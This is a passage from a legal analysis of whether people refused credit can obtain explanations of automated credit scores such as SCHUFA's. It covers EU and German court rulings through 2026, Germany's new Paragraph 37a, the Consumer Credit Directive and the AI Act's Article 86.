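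Richard de la Tour expected real conflicts to be rare, since people are not entitled to the algorithm. Langenbucher and Bauer likewise think that an explanation of one person's score will usually not allow anyone to reconstruct the model. This is less certain for very simple scores. If the bureau in the example told each applicant her points for every factor, three applicants in different bands would together know all twelve values. But a secret that customers can work out this easily may not deserve much weight when the interests are weighed. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, argues that secrecy should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases. The Court did not go that far. It ruled out a complete refusal but did not indicate how much weight secrecy should otherwise have.

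It is also unclear whether the applicant sees any of the disputed material. The Vienna court had asked what minimum she must receive if the rest goes only to a judge, and listed seven items, including the input data and their influence on the score. The Court did not adopt the list. Article 9 of the trade secrets directive offers a possible model. In litigation over the misuse of a trade secret, it lets a court restrict access to a small group, which must include at least one person from each party and their lawyers. The Court quoted this article but did not say whether it applies to requests for an explanation. If it does not, a judge could decide based on material that neither the applicant nor her lawyer can comment on.

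The Court also did not settle who checks the explanation. The expert had proposed comparing CK's score with those of other people, and Richard de la Tour thought that anonymised examples might help her understand the decision. An authority or court that has the model could test the explanation by recalculating the score. But the procedure in the judgment begins only when a company pleads secrecy, and a company that gives a false explanation has no reason to plead it. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a supervisory authority can demand all the information it needs, but someone normally has to give it a reason to be suspicious. CK could do that because the bureau had sent her a good score after the operator had refused her for bad credit, but a more plausible false explanation might never have been discovered.

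Metikoš also fears that companies will use the balancing procedure to delay, because the authorities are already overloaded. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that the bureau had broken the law and the Court's answer on what the bureau had to explain. The Vienna court still had to decide what she would receive.

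## What can a rejected applicant obtain in practice?

Since October 2026, an applicant in Germany can demand an explanation of her SCHUFA score if she can show that a company turned her down at about the time it received the score. She does not have to prove what happened inside the company. But the explanation does not get her the loan, and few people have received an explanation so far.

### What the lower courts disagreed about

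Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score counts as an automated decision only if the lender draws strongly on it, and German courts have disagreed about how an applicant can prove this. The regional court in Bayreuth made the proof fairly easy in its decision of 29 April 2025, published as *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The claimant had asked a series of banks for consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. SCHUFA argued that she had to prove decisive reliance for each refusal, and that its contracts forbade customers to process the score automatically.

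The court presumed that the banks had relied on the scores because they had paid for them. It added that a lender handling small loans in bulk would hardly re-examine a refusal after a bad SCHUFA report. SCHUFA offered no evidence that its customers had decided in some other way. The claimant still had to show that she had failed to get a particular loan, so the court went through SCHUFA's list of enquiries with her one by one. Her own bank's refusal did not help her case, because SCHUFA had not sent that bank a score.

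For each remaining enquiry, SCHUFA had to disclose the score, the data behind it, and what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, it had to recalculate the score without all of them. In the previous section's points table, for example, an applicant with three unpaid debts gets no points for that factor, and she would still get none with two. Removing one debt at a time would therefore show no effect, although together the debts lower her score by 40 points.

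LG Bayreuth based this method on paragraph 62 of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. It thought applicants could do more with such figures than with a formula, and competitors could not use them to rebuild SCHUFA's system. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness, although it thought the banks might well have refused her even if SCHUFA had followed the rules. But it rejected her attempts to stop the automated scoring and made her pay three quarters of the costs of the case. Logan reports in *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* that a man in Bremen won a case against SCHUFA after complaining that its automatic scoring had disadvantaged him.

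The Court of Justice's later ruling in *Quirin Privatbank* (C-655/23, 4 September 2025) supports damages like those in Bayreuth. The Court held that negative feelings such as fear or annoyance can be compensable damage under the GDPR. The claimant has to show that she has these feelings and that the infringement caused them.

Several appeal courts were stricter about proof. In July 2025 the higher regional court in Munich took the view that Article 22 does not protect anyone from the mere calculation of a probability (OLG München, 2025). A claimant who wanted to stop the scoring had to show specifically that a company's decision in his case rested decisively, if not entirely, on the score. Pfitzer also counts the appeal courts in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Nuremberg and Stuttgart among the stricter ones. Few applicants could meet this standard, because a bank has little reason to tell them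 how it decided.

The higher regional court in Dresden, at the other extreme, considered it irrelevant whether the score had actually affected the claimant. Its judgments gave the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, the opportunity to settle the matter.

### The rulings of 21 October 2026

The leading case, I ZR 227/25, began with a letter that SCHUFA sent a man on 4 October 2023. According to Pfitzer, it listed every score about him that SCHUFA had sent to customers in the previous twelve months, each with a probability of payment and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. For enquiries by the same bank, the probabilities ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA adjusts its scores to the customer's industry and the type of transaction, as LG Bayreuth recorded, so the spread may have had an ordinary reason, but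 the letter did not include one.

The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed the man's claim for an explanation. On appeal, the Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influenced his score "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the score was. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set the order aside and sent the case back to Dresden, along with three parallel cases.

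It agreed with the Dresden court that SCHUFA had made an automated decision by calculating the score. But it held that the decision significantly affects a person only if a third party relies decisively on the score when concluding, performing or ending a contract. SCHUFA said that it calculates one figure, the "basic score", only for the consumer's information and never sends it to customers. If the Dresden court finds this is true, the man has no right to an explanation of that figure.

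However, the Federal Court of Justice sided with applicants on proof. It relied on the principle of effectiveness, which requires that people can enforce their EU rights in practice. The applicant must show that the bureau sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, made an adverse decision about a contract at around the same time. A court then presumes that the company relied decisively on the score, unless the bureau casts doubt on this. The Federal Court of Justice did not think that banks' statutory duty to assess creditworthiness themselves rebutted the presumption, because the duty does not show how much weight they give the score in practice.

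An applicant can therefore make her case with a dated refusal and SCHUFA's list of the scores it has sent out. The lists in these cases went back only twelve months, so she should ask for hers soon after the refusal.

The court also said that if the Dresden court finds that there was an automated decision, SCHUFA would have to give the man more than a list of data types with ratings from "++" to "–". It would have to explain the criteria it uses for each rating and how it weights the data types against one another. It would also have to address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. It could not refuse simply by calling all this a trade secret.

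But the GDPR does not entitle the applicant to learn how meaningful the score is, because information on a model's scientific reliability goes beyond the right of access. LG Bayreuth had rejected the same request, remarking that a probability value is a probability value. An applicant may therefore learn why her probability is 80% without learning how often people with that score actually pay.

SCHUFA celebrated the rulings as a success, and formally they were. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, concluded that they bring clarity but also higher hurdles. The hurdles are higher than under the Dresden judgments, which required no harm, but much lower than in Munich or Stuttgart. The four claimants still have no explanation, and they will have to reword their requests because the Federal Court of Justice found the phrase "most strongly" too vague for a court order.

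### Does the right come too late?

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomed the presumption but called the rest of the ruling a fatal change of course. Someone who only wants to know how SCHUFA calculates her score now has to wait until she has been refused a loan or a flat. In Hubrig's view, this reduces the right of access from a means of controlling one's own data to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

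The wording of Article 15(1)(h) gives the applicant some support. It refers to "the existence of automated decision-making", not to a decision already taken, and the same words in Articles 13 and 14 apply before any lender has made a decision. If those words always required a completed refusal, a bureau would hardly ever have to give notice. The phrase "at least in those cases" also allows for a wider duty.

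But all three provisions refer to Article 22(1). The *SCHUFA* judgment tied the significant effect requirement to a third party's conduct towards "that person", and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* derived the right to an explanation mainly from the need to contest a decision. Because someone whom no company has turned down has nothing to contest yet, the Federal Court of Justice has the better argument about explaining individual results. Its reading is less convincing for general information about how the system works, which a bureau can give at any time and a person could use before applying for a loan.

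### What OQ and CK obtained

OQ won her case in Wiesbaden on 19 November 2025, seven years after she first complained to the Hesse data protection authority. According to a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, the court held that abstract or general information was not enough and that SCHUFA had to improve its answer by setting out the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her.

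Because OQ had sued the authority, the court ordered the authority to act against SCHUFA by means of its own choosing. A complaint to a supervisory authority is free, but even if it succeeds, the applicant gets an explanation only after the authority has made the company give one. An applicant who sues the bureau directly can obtain an order against it, and possibly damages, but risks having to pay costs, as the Bayreuth claimant did.

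There is no known published decision on what CK finally received in Vienna. Later Austrian applicants have had difficulty obtaining an explanation. In one case, a mail-order company looked up a man's score in April 2019. He asked the credit bureau for information in 2021, and in January 2022 the data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the order in November 2025, because the mail-order company could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by invoice or in instalments.

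The Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, overturned that judgment on 11 June 2026. The lower court had established what the company could do to customers with bad scores, but not whether it had refused this man anything. The German presumption would not have helped him on those findings, because it also requires an adverse decision. The presumption would help an Austrian applicant who can prove a refusal but not the reason for it. The Federal Court of Justice based it on EU law, so Austrian courts could adopt the same reasoning, although a German judgment does not bind them.

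### Paragraph 37a

Germany has replaced Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, the scoring rule that the Court of Justice had called into question. The new Paragraph 37a came into force on 20 November 2026. An earlier draft had lapsed when the previous parliament ended, and the new government attached the provision to the bill that transposed the EU's Consumer Credit Directive.

Paragraph 37a uses the exception in Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR for automated decisions that national law authorises. If a credit bureau meets Paragraph 37a's conditions, the prohibition in Article 22(1) no longer applies to its scores, even when lenders draw strongly on them. No exception covered SCHUFA in the Bayreuth case. The court found Paragraph 31 inapplicable and saw no contract between SCHUFA and the claimant, and SCHUFA had not claimed that she had consented.

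However, the new exception does not remove the duty to explain. The Federal Court of Justice held that the right of access applies whether or not an automated decision is lawful.

In return for the permission, the legislature restricted the data that bureaus may use. The lapsed draft of 2024 barred sensitive data as defined in the GDPR, the person's name, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, and addresses. The Bayreuth claimant had unsuccessfully asked the court to ban the same items. The bill of February 2026 again barred address data without exception. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to this ban, and although it supported the aim of legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment, it thought the bill failed to achieve it. The ban on addresses matters to people who have paid all their bills but whose neighbours have not. SCHUFA told the Bayreuth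 court that it used such neighbourhood data only when it had no other information about a person.

Paragraph 37a also gives applicants more information. SCHUFA must now disclose what influences its score most, as Schaaf (2026), in *Schufa*, reported on the day the provision came into force. The 2024 draft, which Blasek (2025) discussed, would have required a bureau to disclose on request:

- the data and criteria it had used;
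- the weights of those with the most influence;
- how meaningful the particular score was; and
- the scores it had produced and who had received them.

The Federal Court of Justice could not find the third item in the GDPR, and Pfitzer turns to Paragraph 37a here. An applicant who sues under the new provision should still avoid asking for whatever influenced her score "most strongly", since that wording failed in October, but she could ask for the weight of every criterion.

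On 26 November Germany's data protection authorities, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, published *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). They interpret Paragraph 37a as only an exception to the prohibition in Article 22, not a legal basis for processing personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists the possible legal bases exhaustively, and the SCHUFA judgment does not let member states add to them. A bureau that meets every condition of Paragraph 37a must therefore still show, for example, that its legitimate interests outweigh those of the person scored.

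On this reading, Paragraph 37a applies directly only to automated decisions, so its limits on data do not directly bind a bureau whose customers give the score little weight. To narrow this gap, the Datenschutzkonferenz asked companies that rely on legitimate interests to consider the reasons behind the new limits when they weigh those interests, whether or not the scoring leads to an automated decision. The additional information duties presumably also depend on an automated decision, and they have no such substitute. Paragraph 37a would then do little for the person Hubrig has in mind, who wants to understand her score before she applies for anything.

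### SCHUFA's new score

That person may get more from SCHUFA's new score, which the company has been introducing since spring 2026. It uses twelve criteria, whereas Blasek put the number behind the old scores at more than 250. The twelve include payment problems, recent credit enquiries and the age of the oldest credit card, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA has also offered consumers a free online account since December 2025, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*.

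With twelve criteria, a full explanation fits on a page, and a consumer can see how another credit card would affect her score before she applies for one. SCHUFA can also hardly claim that criteria it has published are secret. But a simpler model is not necessarily fairer. Members of the Bundestag pointed out in a parliamentary question that the switch to the new model can change people's ratings even if they pay their bills as before. An applicant also cannot learn the lender's cut-off from the new score.

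### Rights against the lender

The Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225 addresses that last problem by placing duties on the lender. Member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026, the day Paragraph 37a came into force. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

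The word "involves" makes this right easier to use than the one in the GDPR. The consumer does not need to show that the decision was solely automated or that the lender drew strongly on a bureau's score, so an employee's careful review of the file does not defeat the claim. If a lender rejects an application after consulting a credit database, the directive also requires it to tell the consumer which database it used and what the result of the consultation was. The consumer can use that answer as evidence against the bureau.

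To learn how the bureau calculated the score, the consumer still has to rely on her right against the bureau. The directive also covers only credit, so it probably would not have helped CK, whose dispute concerned an ordinary mobile phone contract, and it does not help someone a landlord has turned down.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. As under the directive, this right applies even if a human took the final decision.

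Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will matter most for decisions that fall outside both the GDPR's rule and the directive. A possible example is a landlord's decision to choose another tenant after reading a credit report, if the landlord counts as a professional user and the bureau's model counts as AI. But the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so applicants can hardly rely on Article 86 before then.

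The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would let a bank rely on the GDPR's contract exception for an automatic refusal even if its staff could easily have examined the application.

A credit bureau probably could not do the same, because it has no contract with the applicant. The English version of Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract with "a" data controller, which might include the bank, but the German version says "the" controller, which in a case against SCHUFA means SCHUFA. On the German wording, bureaus would gain little from the change and would still need a law such as Paragraph 37a.
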